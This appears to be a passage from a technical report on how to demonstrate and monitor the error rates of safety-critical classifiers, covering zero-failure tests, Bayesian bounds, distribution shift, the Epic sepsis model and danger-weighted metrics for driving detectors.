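If there are no errors, only the first term of the sum remains. The bound then solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, and the number of cases needed is

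n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

| Claimed error rate | Cases needed with no errors |
|---|---|
| below 5% | 59 |
| below 1% | 299 |
| below 0.1% | 2,995 |
| below 0.01% | 29,956 |

The number of error-free tests needed to support a claimed error rate p is always close to 3/p. The weld classifier becomes cheaper than the inspector once it misses fewer than 1 in 270 of these defects. To show that it meets that rate, the operator would need to test it on 808 of them without a miss.

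*Zero-Failure Testing of Binary Classifiers* (Ivrissimtzis, Concannon and colleagues, 2024) proposes zero-failure tests for software that estimates customers' ages at self-checkout tills. An under-age customer counts as a positive. The regulator requires the software to catch every under-age person in the test, and the shop then measures how many adults its staff would have to check by hand.

A developer can also allow some errors if the test is larger. The table lists the test plans that demonstrate an error rate below 1% with 95% confidence.

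| Errors permitted | Cases needed | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.5% | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 473 | 32% | 92% |
| 2 | 628 | 39% | 97% |
| 5 | 1,049 | 57% | 99.9% |

All four plans are equally strict towards a classifier that errs 1% of the time. But the zero-failure test rejects a quarter of classifiers that are ten times better than required, so a developer who expects an occasional error may prefer to run the extra cases.

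The developer has to choose the plan before the test. If the developer plans 299 cases but extends the test to 473 when one error turns up, and judges the result as though 473 had been the plan, a classifier with a true error rate of 1% has a 7.6% chance of passing instead of 5%.

Ivrissimtzis and colleagues prefer to allow no errors where testing is cheap. They argue that a permitted error is ambiguous, because it could be a deliberate trade of misses against false alarms or an allowance for bad test images. The drawback is that a single outlier can raise the threshold. In their own simulation, the lowest threshold that caught all 600 under-age people was an estimated age of 26.9 because of one outlier. With 1,500 different people, it was 25.1.

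### Positives, prevalence and enriched test sets

Only positive cases count towards recall, so to claim that a classifier misses fewer than 1% of positives, the developer needs to test it on 299 positives without a miss. If one case in 1,000 is positive, that takes about 299,000 randomly drawn cases, all of them labelled. If none of the roughly 298,700 negatives caused a false alarm, the same test would show a false positive rate below about 0.001%.

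Developers therefore usually enrich the test set by collecting positives separately until they have enough. This cuts the labelling from 299,000 cases to a few hundred, but the safety argument then requires two more pieces of evidence.

The first is evidence that the collected positives resemble those that occur in use. Hospital records include only the tumours that somebody found. If 10% of the tumours in a screening programme are of a faint kind absent from the records, and the classifier misses half of those, a recall of 99% on the enriched set becomes about 94% in the programme. Collecting more positives from the same records would narrow the confidence interval but would not correct the overestimate.

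The developer also needs many negatives. If a classifier correctly labels every case in a test set of 299 positives and 299 negatives, its measured precision is 100%, but the test only shows that its false positive rate is below 1%. At a prevalence of 1 in 1,000, a false positive rate of 1% would mean a precision of about 9%.

Measured specificity also depends on which negatives are in the test. Beleites and colleagues trained a classifier to tell five types of cell apart, including two kinds of breast cancer cell and one of leukaemia. Red blood cells are easy to recognise by their haemoglobin, so adding more of them to the test raises the measured specificity for a cancer class, even though the classifier is no better at the difficult job of telling cancers apart. Even random guessing had a specificity of 77% to 85% in this task.

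### Hoeffding's inequality and the binomial bound

For the detector of No Entry signs in his aircraft braking system, Pai arrives at a much larger test than these formulas suggest. The measured miss rate must be at most 0.1 and the true rate at most 0.124. He takes half of this gap, 0.012, as the tolerance ε, and allows a probability δ of 0.001 that the measured and true rates differ by more than that. Hoeffding's inequality, a general limit on how far an average can stray from its expected value, then gives

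n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²) = ln(2,000) / (2 × 0.012²)

which is 26,393 independent samples.

The required sample size is large partly because Pai requires 99.9% confidence instead of 95%, uses only half of the available gap, and guards against errors in both directions, although only underestimating the miss rate is dangerous. A one-sided version of the inequality gives about 24,000 samples, and the exact binomial calculation for the same one-sided claim gives about 6,500.

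The remaining difference arises because Hoeffding's inequality holds for any distribution of a bounded quantity, so it has to allow for the most variable results. These occur at an error rate of 50%, where the variance of a single result is 0.25, compared with only about 0.1 at a miss rate near 0.1. The inequality is also slightly loose even at 50%.

The gap between the Hoeffding and binomial requirements widens as the claimed error rate falls. To show a rate below 1% with 95% confidence after a test without errors, the one-sided Hoeffding formula requires 14,979 cases and the binomial formula 299. For a rate below 0.1%, the figures are about 1.5 million and 2,995. Hoeffding's requirement grows with 1/p², where p is the claimed upper limit on the error rate, while the binomial requirement grows with 1/p.

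Pai acknowledges that his figure is a worst case and that other methods would allow a smaller sample. There is little reason not to use the binomial bound for a count of hits and misses. Hoeffding's inequality is more useful for other bounded scores whose distribution is unknown, such as how well a drawn box fits an object. It also requires independent samples, so Pai's 26,393 samples can't be correlated images.

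### Frames, patients and batches

Because video frames of the same sign tend to share their errors, each extra frame adds little information about how often the detector fails.

If each encounter contributes m frames and the errors within an encounter have a correlation of ρ, a standard approximation for the equivalent number of independent frames is

effective sample = frames / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

A test of 30,000 frames from 600 encounters is equivalent to about 5,100 independent frames if the correlation between frames from the same encounter is 0.1, about 1,200 if it is 0.5, and only 600 if it is 1. A developer who found no errors and treated all 30,000 frames as independent would claim a miss rate below 0.01%. If the developer counted encounters instead, the same test would support only a claim that the rate is below 0.5%.

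Counting encounters also lets the developer count a failure only when the system as a whole fails. Showing that a system meets Pai's limit of 2 missed signs in 10,000 taxi operations would take 14,978 operations without a missed sign. That would require many trials or realistic simulations, but they would test the safety requirement directly, without assuming how misses cluster.

Encounters can depend on each other too. A shuttle that passes the same four signs 75 times each has 300 encounters with only four signs. Beleites and colleagues advise counting at the highest level of the data's hierarchy, such as counting patients rather than the measurements taken from each one.

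Their cell data show how large the effect can be. They had about 2,550 light-scattering measurements of single cells, but these came from only five blood donors and five batches of each cultured cell line. They estimated recall by repeatedly training on some of the data and testing on the rest, first splitting the data by individual measurement and then by donor or batch:

| Cell type | Recall, split by measurement | Recall, split by donor or batch |
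|---|---|---|
| Red blood cells | 99% | 97% |
| White blood cells | 97% | 87% |
| Breast cancer (MCF-7) | 91% | 31% |
| Breast cancer (BT-20) | 75% | 38% |
| Leukaemia | 89% | 30% |

Guessing would give about 20%. The first split put cells from the same batch in both the training and test sets, so the classifier could use peculiarities of the batch. A confidence interval calculated from hundreds of measurements would have been narrow and excluded the lower figure.

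### Using a test set more than once

Suppose a developer tests 20 versions of a classifier on the same 299 positives and releases one that makes no errors. If every version has a true miss rate of 1%, each has about a 5% chance of making no errors. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one version makes none is 64%. Versions of one model tend to make similar errors, so the real chance would be lower, but usually still well above 5%.

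If the developer plans for 20 attempts in advance, correcting for this takes only about twice as many positives. Dividing the permitted 5% among the attempts leaves 0.25% for each, and ln(0.0025)/ln(0.99) gives 597 positives instead of 299. The correction works even if the versions are similar. It also works if the team improves the classifier between attempts, provided that the team learns only that the last version failed and stops at the first pass, because the test images then have no other way to influence the next version.

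The correction fails once the team looks at the missed images and retrains the classifier to recognise them, because the team has then fitted the classifier to the test set. In the extreme case, the classifier could memorise all 597 positives and still miss many new ones, so the team needs new test cases.

Choosing the threshold after seeing the results is another form of reuse, and Ivrissimtzis and colleagues warn that it could make their method too optimistic. For their exact rule, the warning is probably too strong. If the positives are a random sample, the chance that more than a share p of all positives lie beyond the most extreme of the n sampled is (1 − p)ⁿ, as in the zero-failure formula. The guarantee no longer holds if the developer discards an outlier after seeing where it puts the threshold.

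Detecting small differences between versions takes even more data. Beleites and colleagues find that 75 to 100 independent cases are usually enough to test a good but imperfect classifier with reasonable precision, whereas showing that one classifier is better than another often takes hundreds.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

A confidence bound does not account for what engineers knew before the test. Bayesian inference accounts for this knowledge by starting from a prior, a probability distribution over the possible error rates, and updating it with the test results. But few people could justify a complete distribution for the error rate of a new classifier.

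Conservative Bayesian inference requires an assessor to state only a partial belief, such as 90% confidence that the error rate is at most 1 in 10,000. Many priors are consistent with that belief. The method finds the one that gives the safety claim the least support after the test, and reports the resulting confidence in the claim.

Let a be the assessor's initial confidence that the error rate is at most t, and let b be the higher rate that the safety claim has to rule out. After n cases without an error, the worst prior puts probability a exactly at t, the acceptable rate at which a clean run is least likely. It puts the other 1 − a just above b, the unacceptable rate at which a clean run is most likely. The lowest possible confidence in the claim is then

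a(1 − t)ⁿ / [a(1 − t)ⁿ + (1 − a)(1 − b)ⁿ]

With a = 0.9, t = 1 in 10,000 and b = 1 in 1,000, the assessor reaches 95% confidence after 830 error-free cases, compared with 2,995 for the ordinary zero-failure test. The assessor needs fewer cases only because the test starts from an initial confidence of 90% and has to raise it to 95%. With an initial confidence of 50%, the assessor would need 3,270 cases.

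The method is therefore conservative about everything except the belief the assessor supplies. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, suggest basing that belief on earlier independent tests, the rigour of development and experience with similar systems. They also suggest repeating the calculation with other defensible values, and a reviewer should repeat it with a sceptical value of *a*.

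Salako and Muhammad also use the method to question the assumption that cases are independent. In one calculation, the claimed bound is 1 in 100 and the assessor is not certain that decisions are independent. As error-free decisions accumulate, the lowest confidence in the bound first rises and then falls towards zero. This is because a very long run without errors could mean that the classifier is good or that driving conditions have stayed easy. The less an assessor trusts independence, the sooner further driving of the same kind stops raising that confidence.

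### Logs without error types

Developers may want to use records from vehicles already on the road as well as dedicated tests. Salako and Muhammad give the example of a monitor in a self-driving car that checks each planned manoeuvre and either allows it or intervenes. They invent a log of 50,000 decisions made within one narrow set of conditions, such as dry city junctions in daylight at a certain speed. Two decisions are false positives (unnecessary interventions), two are false negatives and the other 49,996 are correct. They use the log to illustrate the inputs and do not calculate a confidence from it.

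If the decisions are independent, the binomial bound puts the total error rate below about 0.018%. This bound is little help in estimating recall, which depends on how many of the 50,000 situations called for an intervention. With two misses, the monitor caught 99.6% of them if there were 500, but only 90% if there were 20, in which case the true recall could be as low as 72%. If the log recorded only "four errors", there would be no way to tell how many were misses and how many were false alarms.

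Salako and Muhammad prove that using the most pessimistic prior to allow for the missing detail can still give an assessor too much confidence. A smaller example shows why. The assessor has the same belief and claim as in the previous calculation (a = 0.9, t = 1 in 10,000, b = 1 in 1,000), sees one error in 8,000 decisions, and also believes that the total error rate cannot be below 1 in a million.

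| What the assessor knows | Lowest confidence in the claim |
|---|---|
| One error of unknown type | 96% |
| One miss, and each type of error has a probability of at least 1 in 2 million | 86% |
| One miss, with no minimum for each type separately | 0% |

A sceptic who knows only that a monitor made an error can assume that a good monitor would almost never err, which makes the error evidence that this monitor is bad. If the sceptic also knows that the error was a miss, they can assume that nearly all of a good monitor's few errors would be false alarms, which makes the miss stronger evidence. If they can assume that a good monitor never misses, a single miss is conclusive, and no amount of later success restores any confidence in the monitor.

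The log without types passes a 95% requirement here only because it omits the detail that the harsher interpretation depends on. The gap is larger in Salako and Muhammad's scenario. After about 900 billion error-free decisions and one error, an assessor who knows the type and sets a minimum for each type needs around 10 trillion more decisions to regain 95% confidence, roughly a thousand times as many as an assessor without the types.

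The zero in the last row is extreme, and few engineers would believe that a monitor that makes errors makes only false alarms. Salako and Muhammad say that an assessor need not hold the worst prior, but that the stated evidence doesn't exclude it. The practical remedy is to record the type of each error and gather evidence about how rare each type can plausibly be. If the types are already lost, Salako and Muhammad recommend calculating the confidence for every possible split between false positives and false negatives and using the lowest. If no errors occurred, all the calculations agree because there are no error types to distinguish.

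Interpreting even a detailed log takes judgement. When the monitor intervenes and nothing bad happens, the car may have been safe anyway, so somebody has to reconstruct what would have happened without the intervention. Salako and Muhammad do not account for the uncertainty in these reconstructions.

### Error rates too low to test

Some safety objectives are far too strict to verify by testing. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers software that is allowed a one-in-a-billion probability of failure during a ten-hour mission. Its mean time to failure is about 10 billion hours. Testing one copy would take over a million years on average to produce the first failure, and testing 10,000 copies at once would take 114 years.

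Engineers hoped to shorten the testing with reliability growth models, which extrapolate from how quickly a program improves as programmers fix its bugs. Butler and Finelli fitted such a model to an experimental program whose probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 over the first six fixes. According to the model, the program would meet the objective after 23 fixes, but finding the last of those bugs would take about 340,000 years. They also reject multiplying the small failure probabilities of separately written programs, because nobody can test whether such programs fail independently at these rates.

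Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion about testing, reliability growth models and good engineering practice. Combining these kinds of evidence raises the level of reliability that engineers can demonstrate, but not enough to establish ultrahigh dependability.

Kalra and Paddock later applied the statistical argument to self-driving cars and concluded that road testing alone cannot feasibly demonstrate their reliability. If the limit is one fatal crash per 100 million miles, the zero-failure formula requires about 300 million miles without a fatal crash. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need almost 14 years. Five thousand cars would need about 100 days, but a fleet that large would probably already be in public service. Any substantial software update during the test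 would also weaken the evidence from earlier miles.

One reply is that many systems have less demanding targets. Butler and Finelli also make an exception for slow systems that engineers can test quickly. If software receives one input a day and a test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time in their example falls from over a million years to 1.3 years. Engineers can also test image classifiers quickly on recorded scenes, but the tests still need enough independent, correctly labelled positives. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) argues that measuring software reliability is possible in at least one meaningful case, though probably not practical in every case. Where it is possible, not measuring it can mean missing a chance to reduce risk.

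Engineers can also infer reliability from how they built the software. Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, explain that careful development and checking give engineers confidence that faults are rare, and they infer from this that failures will be rare too. This inference works best for software that could plausibly contain no faults, and is much weaker for a learned classifier, which normally makes some errors even on its own test set.

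Salako and Muhammad describe a third approach, confidence bootstrapping, in which the operator expands the fleet in stages instead of proving the final rate before release. The operator starts with a few vehicles and uses conservative Bayesian inference to bound the probability of a failure over a limited period ahead. If the vehicles run without failure, the operator can justify a larger fleet for the next period. The early passengers and other road users still bear an unmeasured risk, so the operator has to justify the first stage by other means, such as low speeds or an attendant who can stop the car.

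## Does a measured error rate hold in use?

A confidence bound on an error rate holds only if the test cases are like a random sample of the cases the classifier will meet in operation. A difference between the test data and the data met in operation is called a distribution shift. The inputs, the prevalence of each class, or the link between an input and its correct label can change. Even without a shift, a measured rate can be wrong if some of the test labels are wrong.

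### How the rate can change

Inputs change when a car drives into weather that the test images lacked, or when a hospital buys a new scanner. They also change slowly. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* argues that every medical model has an expiry date, usually unstated, because patients grow older on average, treatments improve and hospitals record data differently. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* tests a model for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model was trained on intensive-care patients from 2008 to 2010, and the paper compares its results in those years with its results in 2017 to 2019. Among 100 later patients, 11 of them with sepsis, the model would miss about one more case and raise about seven more false alarms.

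A change in prevalence alters precision but not recall or the false positive rate, provided that the mix of cases within each class stays the same. That condition often fails when a class contains several kinds of case. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) constructs a three-class example in which a classifier labels a quarter of C cases as A but never labels B cases as A. If B and C are equally common, the false positive rate for A is 12.5%. If C becomes three times as common as B while the prevalence of A stays the same, the rate rises to 18.75%, even though the classifier has not changed. Recall for A stays at 75%.

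The link between input and label changes when the same input starts to call for a different label. A patient's record could show the same cough and fever in January and April 2020 but call for a different diagnosis in each month. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (Lafrance, Khoury and Tremblay, 2026) points out that software that monitors only the inputs can miss this kind of change, because the inputs may look the same.

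Wrong labels can make a measured rate too high or too low. Suppose 100 of 10,000 scans show a tumour, and the people who label the scans wrongly mark 50 healthy ones as tumours. A perfect classifier would then have a measured recall of only 67%, because the 50 healthy scans it correctly cleared would count as missed tumours. If the labellers instead overlook 10 of the 100 tumours, and the classifier overlooks the same 10 but finds the other 90, its measured recall is 100% although its true recall is 90%. Shared mistakes like these are plausible when a classifier has learned from labels made by similar people.

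### A weakness that the average hides

Suppose a pedestrian detector has a recall of 99.5% for 95% of the people it encounters and 90% for the other 5%, who are, say, wearing dark clothes at night. For 20,000 people, the counts are:

| | People | Missed | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cases | 19,000 | 95 | 99.5% |
| Dark clothes at night | 1,000 | 100 | 90.0% |
| All | 20,000 | 195 | 99.0% |

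The average of 99.0% is correct, but just over half of the misses occur in a group that makes up 5% of people. Someone in that group is 20 times as likely to be missed as someone outside it.

A test large enough to measure average recall can be far too small to measure recall for the difficult 5% of people. A random sample of 299 people would include about 15 from this group. Even if the detector found all 15, its recall for the group could be as low as 82% at 95% confidence. The developer can add more people from the group to the test set, but only if they have thought of the group beforehand.

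### Separate estimates for each situation

CUBICS, the method of Herd and colleagues, makes this kind of breakdown systematic. Three context dimensions with two values each, such as rain (yes or no), wind (high or low) and time (day or night), give eight situations, and the method keeps a separate count of successes and failures for each one. With r successes and s failures, the estimated probability of success is

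(r + 1) / (r + s + 2)

which starts at 50% when there are no data and approaches the observed share as evidence accumulates. A measure of uncertainty, 2 / (r + s + 2), shrinks at the same time. (Herd and colleagues express both in subjective logic, a calculus that keeps belief and uncertainty apart.) If the system is unsure of the weather, it splits the evidence. A failure under an 80% chance of rain adds 0.8 of a failure to the rainy situation and 0.2 to the dry one.

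The overall estimate is then an average over situations, weighted by how often each occurs:

overall recall = Σ P(situation) × recall in that situation

Herd and colleagues tried this on YOLOv12, a recent version of the YOLO object detector, with 10,000 validation images from BDD100K, a collection of driving scenes with weather and lighting labels. The results for detecting people include:

| Situation | People | Missed | Estimated recall | Uncertainty |
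|---|---|---|---|---|
| All images pooled | 24,650 | 8,549 | 65.3% | 0.01% |
| Clear, daytime | 4,242 | 1,484 | 65.0% | 0.05% |
| Rainy, night | 375 | 157 | 58.1% | 0.5% |
| Foggy, dawn or dusk | 22 | 17 | 25.0% | 8.3% |

Because the weights come from the same images, weighting the situations gives the same overall recall as pooling, 65.3%. The weighted estimate is about 21 times as uncertain because it includes doubt about the rare situations and about how often each one occurs. The weights are more useful when operating conditions differ from the dataset. If half of the people a fleet encountered were in clear daylight and half on rainy nights, the recall calculated from the table would be about 62%.

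The foggy situation accounts for only 17 of the 8,549 misses, so this detector's main problem is its performance in ordinary conditions. The breakdown still matters for people in fog, because the detector misses about three in four of them. Herd and colleagues group this situation with those where recall looks adequate but needs more testing. That is too favorable, because the 22 results, if independent, already put recall below about 42%. The evidence would be weaker if most of the 22 people came from a few photographs.

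The starting assumption also matters more when counts are small. Changing it from 10% to 90% raises the foggy estimate from 22% to 28%, while the clear-day estimate hardly moves. The images contain only one truck on a foggy night. The detector missed it, but the method still estimates recall at 33%, mostly because of the starting assumption.

The number of situations is a more serious limit. Twenty dimensions with two values each produce over a million combinations, and most of them would have no data. Within each situation, the method treats the failure rate as fixed and every miss as equally bad, although missing a nearby pedestrian is worse than missing a distant one half hidden by a parked van. It gives old evidence as much weight as new, so its estimates can lag behind a detector that is getting worse. Wrong weather labels also make different situations look more alike. The method gives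 no estimate for conditions that nobody listed.

### Altered inputs

When the test set contains only 22 people in fog, a developer can add artificial fog to clear images. This is one way to measure robustness. The developer runs the classifier on the original images and then on copies with noise, blur or simulated weather of a fixed strength, keeping the labels. Recall on the altered copies is a separate figure from ordinary recall, and two invented detectors show why it is worth having:

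| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Recall on the original images | 98% | 96% |
| Recall on blurred copies | 70% | 92% |

A developer who looked only at ordinary recall would choose A. If a dirty lens blurs 5% of the images in use, A still has slightly higher overall recall, at 96.6% against 95.8%. B becomes better once more than about one image in 12 is blurred. Because both detectors are tested on the same scenes with and without blur, the comparison also shows that blur caused the drop in recall, which is hard to establish with photographs from different days.

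To convert the robustness figure into an error rate in use, the developer needs to know how often each kind of blur occurs, how strong it is, and whether artificial fog affects the classifier as real fog does. Tests against deliberate attackers are different because an attacker searches for any alteration that makes the classifier fail.

Sahu and Carlan (2024), in *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components*, use altered images as one part of a search for weaknesses. They check which combinations of conditions the test set lacks, add images to fill the gaps, add noise, and keep the additions that lower the score. They tested a stop-sign recogniser and a program that marks railway track in images, and both performed worse on the enlarged test sets. They count a lower score as a success because it shows that the new images have exposed failures. The lower score, like the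 results on AMLAS verification data, therefore does not estimate how often the component will fail in use.

Lafrance and colleagues do something similar for changes in the relationship between input and label. They fit equations describing how the variables in a dataset influence one another, generate artificial cases from them, and then weaken or strengthen one relationship in small steps. The "breaking point" is the smallest change that pushes the classifier's performance below an acceptable level. A breaking point of −35%, for instance, means that performance stays acceptable until the relationship is weakened by 35%. The result depends on the accuracy of the equations, which have a simple linear or logistic form and leave out unmeasured causes.

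### The Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems, whose software holds the medical records of more than half of US hospital patients, released a model that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis. The company reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83. In 2021, University of Michigan researchers reported an AUROC of 0.63 in an independent evaluation.

They used 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 adults between December 2018 and October 2019. The model had calculated a score every 15 minutes, and the researchers counted an alert if the score reached 6, which was within Epic's recommended range:

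| | Alert | No alert |
|---|---|---|
| **Sepsis** (2,552 stays) | 843 | 1,709 |
| **No sepsis** (35,903 stays) | 6,128 | 29,775 |

Recall was 33%, the false positive rate 17% and precision 12%. Only 183 of the patients with correct alerts had not received antibiotics in time. They made up one in 38 of all patients with an alert, which may be the most relevant figure for a hospital.

In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, attributes the gap between the two AUROCs to how Epic identified and dated sepsis cases. Epic took its labels from billing codes, which vary between hospitals and do not reliably show who had sepsis. It also counted sepsis as starting when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a clinical definition and excluded scores produced after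 a clinician had acted. Singh adds that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that Epic had answered a less useful question.

According to Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Epic replied that the researchers had picked a low threshold suited to a rapid response team, and that hospitals need to tune the model before using it. Epic also pointed out that the model could have helped the 183 patients. MedCity News (2021) reports that the company cited a preprint from Colorado in which the model was more accurate than that hospital system's existing warning score. The argument about the threshold is weak, because a higher threshold would reduce false alarms but miss more cases than the 67% already missed, and the AUROC does not depend on the threshold. The argument about local tuning is better, because performance varied widely between sites. *Patient Versus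 Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives AUROCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83 across outside evaluations. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of several hospitals in which the model performed worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common.

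A later University of Michigan study of 77,000 patients, reported in the university's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024), measured how much the timing matters. The model ranked a patient with sepsis above one without it 87% of the time when the researchers included scores from the whole hospital stay. The figure fell to 62% when they used only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53% when they used only scores from before anyone had ordered a blood culture. The researchers suspect that the model was picking up clinicians' suspicions from the tests and treatments they ordered. A test that includes such data can rate a model highly even if its warnings come too late to help.

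Epic released a second version in 2022. It told Becker's Hospital Review, in *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, that it had adopted the international consensus definition of sepsis. Hospitals can also retrain the new model on their own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, evaluated it on 227,091 hospital visits, after each of four health systems had done this retraining. They set the threshold separately at each site to give a recall of 60%:

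| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold for 60% recall | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| False positive rate | 17% | 12% | 6% | 4% |
| Precision | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |
| Recall if those cases count as misses | 42% | 51% | 54% | 48% |

The second version was better than the first at every site, and its AUROC fell by only 0.01 to 0.03 when the evaluation stopped at the first sign that a clinician suspected sepsis. The retraining may have helped, but Epic also changed the type of model and the labels, and Wong and colleagues did not test a version without retraining. A hospital cannot simply copy a threshold from elsewhere. With Emory's threshold of 37, for example, Michigan would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases.

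The last two rows concern patients who met the criteria for sepsis within an hour of arrival, before a blood count was available. Wong and colleagues excluded these patients because Epic advises against using scores from that period. Counting them all as misses is harsh, since there was little time to warn anyone, but the model will catch fewer than 60% of a hospital's sepsis cases when they are included.

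### Monitoring with late or missing labels

Which metrics a developer can track after release depends on which true labels arrive and when. Suppose a classifier screens 100,000 scans a month, 100 of which show tumours, with a recall of 95% and a false positive rate of 1%. It flags 1,094 scans. Radiologists check them all, so the hospital learns the precision within days. The 5 missed tumours are among the 98,906 scans that nobody checks, and a random sample of 1,000 of those would have about a 1 in 20 chance of including any of them. To estimate recall, the hospital could check a larger share of the cleared scans with relatively high scores and correct for the uneven sampling, or wait for missed tumours to cause symptoms. Waiting would bias the estimate towards fast-growing tumours, because they cause symptoms sooner.

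*Model Evaluation in the Dark* (2025) proposes filling in missing labels with probabilities, so that precision, recall and F1 come out as ranges instead of single values. *Machine-learning classification of astronomical sources* (2022) describes a method that needs no new labels. If the classifier's probabilities are calibrated, then

estimated hits = sum of the probabilities of the flagged cases

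estimated misses = sum of the probabilities of the cleared cases

If a classifier flags 100 scans with an average tumour probability of 70% and clears 9,900 with an average of 0.1%, the expected counts are 70 hits and 9.9 misses, which gives an estimated recall of 88%. If the relationship between scans and tumours changes so that twice as many cleared scans contain one, true recall falls to about 78%, but the estimate stays at 88%. Another method reweights old labelled cases to match the new inputs. According to *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026), this method also usually relies on the relationship staying the same.

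These estimates are also too coarse for a strict safety objective. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) compares two such methods for radar. One method's error generally grew as conditions moved away from the training data. The better method's estimates mostly stayed within 0.1 of the true error rate, which is close enough to detect a collapse in performance but not to confirm a miss rate of 1%.

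Simple counts of a model's alerts can give an early warning that its error rate may have changed. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, tracked alerts from the first Epic model as COVID-19 arrived. Between the third week before each hospital system's first case and the third week after it, the daily share of patients with an alert rose from 9% to 21%. Total alerts rose by 43% even though the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. The University of Michigan switched the alerts off after nurses complained. The counts could not show whether the model had become less accurate, because hospitals had cancelled routine surgery and the remaining patients were sicker.

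Developers can also monitor a classifier's inputs for changes. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* describes a system that compares hospital data over a rolling 14-day window. It detected a shift when one hospital changed how often it ordered two blood tests, but not when two other hospitals upgraded a heart test. An input alarm is therefore a reason to collect labels and measure the error rate again. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* found only minor drift between 2016 and 2019 in a model used for US veterans, but still recommends regular audits with set limits on acceptable drift.

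Acting on a classifier's output can bias the labels used to evaluate it. Suppose 100 patients would deteriorate without treatment. The model raises 160 alarms, 80 of them for these patients, and prompt treatment saves 40 of the 80. The records then show 60 deteriorations, 40 with an alarm and 20 without. Measured recall is 67% instead of 80%, and measured precision is 25% instead of 50%. The more effective the treatment, the worse the model looks. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, try to correct for this with causal inference, while *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* suggests trials that randomly assign some hospitals or units to work without the model. Alerts can also make a model look better than it is. The sepsis definition in the four-site study depended on orders for cultures and antibiotics, which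 an alert may prompt a doctor to place, so a false alarm could be counted as correct.

### Shadow mode

A developer can avoid this problem by running a model in shadow mode, where it processes inputs from the actual cameras or patient records and logs its answers, but nobody sees or acts on them. The answers therefore can't influence the labels. Herd and colleagues suggest using shadow mode to get the counts for each situation in CUBICS. In the four-site study, the first Epic model ran silently while the second produced the alerts, so the researchers could compare both on the same patients. The second model's alerts may still have influenced the labels. Running both models silently would have prevented this, but Wong and colleagues explain that the hospitals depended on the alerts for patient care.

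Shadow mode still needs someone to supply the correct answers. If a detector running in shadow mode misses a pedestrian, the miss goes unrecorded unless another sensor or a person notices it. Shadow mode also can't show how nurses would respond to the alerts, or what situations a car would get into by acting on its own decisions.

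## Which errors lead to harm?

Recall counts a missed pedestrian as one miss whether the person is 10 metres or 100 metres ahead of the car. Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, use a formula that shows how different the two cases are. If a car is closing on an object at speed v from a distance R, and its brakes take t seconds to act, it has to slow down at a rate of

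a = v² / (2(R − vt))

to avoid a collision. At 50 km/h and with a delay of 0.3 seconds, a car 100 metres from a pedestrian has to brake at 1 metre per second squared, which is very gentle. From 10 metres it would have to brake at 16.5, but even emergency braking on a dry road reaches only about 10. A camera that takes ten frames a second also gets about 65 more chances to detect the distant pedestrian before the car is 10 metres away.

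The order of the misses matters too. Suppose a pedestrian steps out 30 metres ahead of the same car, and two detectors each miss ten frames in every hundred. One never misses twice in a row, so it detects the pedestrian by the second frame, while the other misses the first ten.

| Frames missed before the first detection | Distance left | Braking needed (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30.0 m | 3.7 |
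| 1 | 28.6 m | 3.9 |
| 10 | 16.1 m | 8.1 |
| 12 | 13.3 m | 10.5 |

Both detectors have a recall of 90%, but the second one forces an emergency stop, and after two more misses the car could not stop in time. The longest run of missed frames is therefore a useful metric too. Here the car can miss at most 11 frames in a row and still stop in time, or 4 on a wet road where it can brake at only 5 metres per second squared. These limits are lower if the software waits for several detections before it acts, as with the 12-image rule for runway signs.

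### Metrics that weight errors by danger

The simplest correction is to calculate recall only for objects that the car could hit. If a detector finds 950 of 1,000 objects but only 30 of the 50 that the car could hit, its recall is 95% overall and 60% for those 50.

To decide which objects matter, Kaul and colleagues draw an ellipse around the car and another around each object. Both ellipses grow over time to cover the places the car and the object could reach by braking, accelerating or swerving. Their filter keeps the object if the ellipses overlap within five seconds. After three seconds each ellipse extends almost 10 metres to either side, so the filter keeps many objects in other lanes. It is sensible to err towards keeping too many, because if the filter drops a dangerous object, any failure to detect that object goes uncounted. On two collections of recorded driving, between 65% and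 93% of the errors fell below the danger thresholds they chose.

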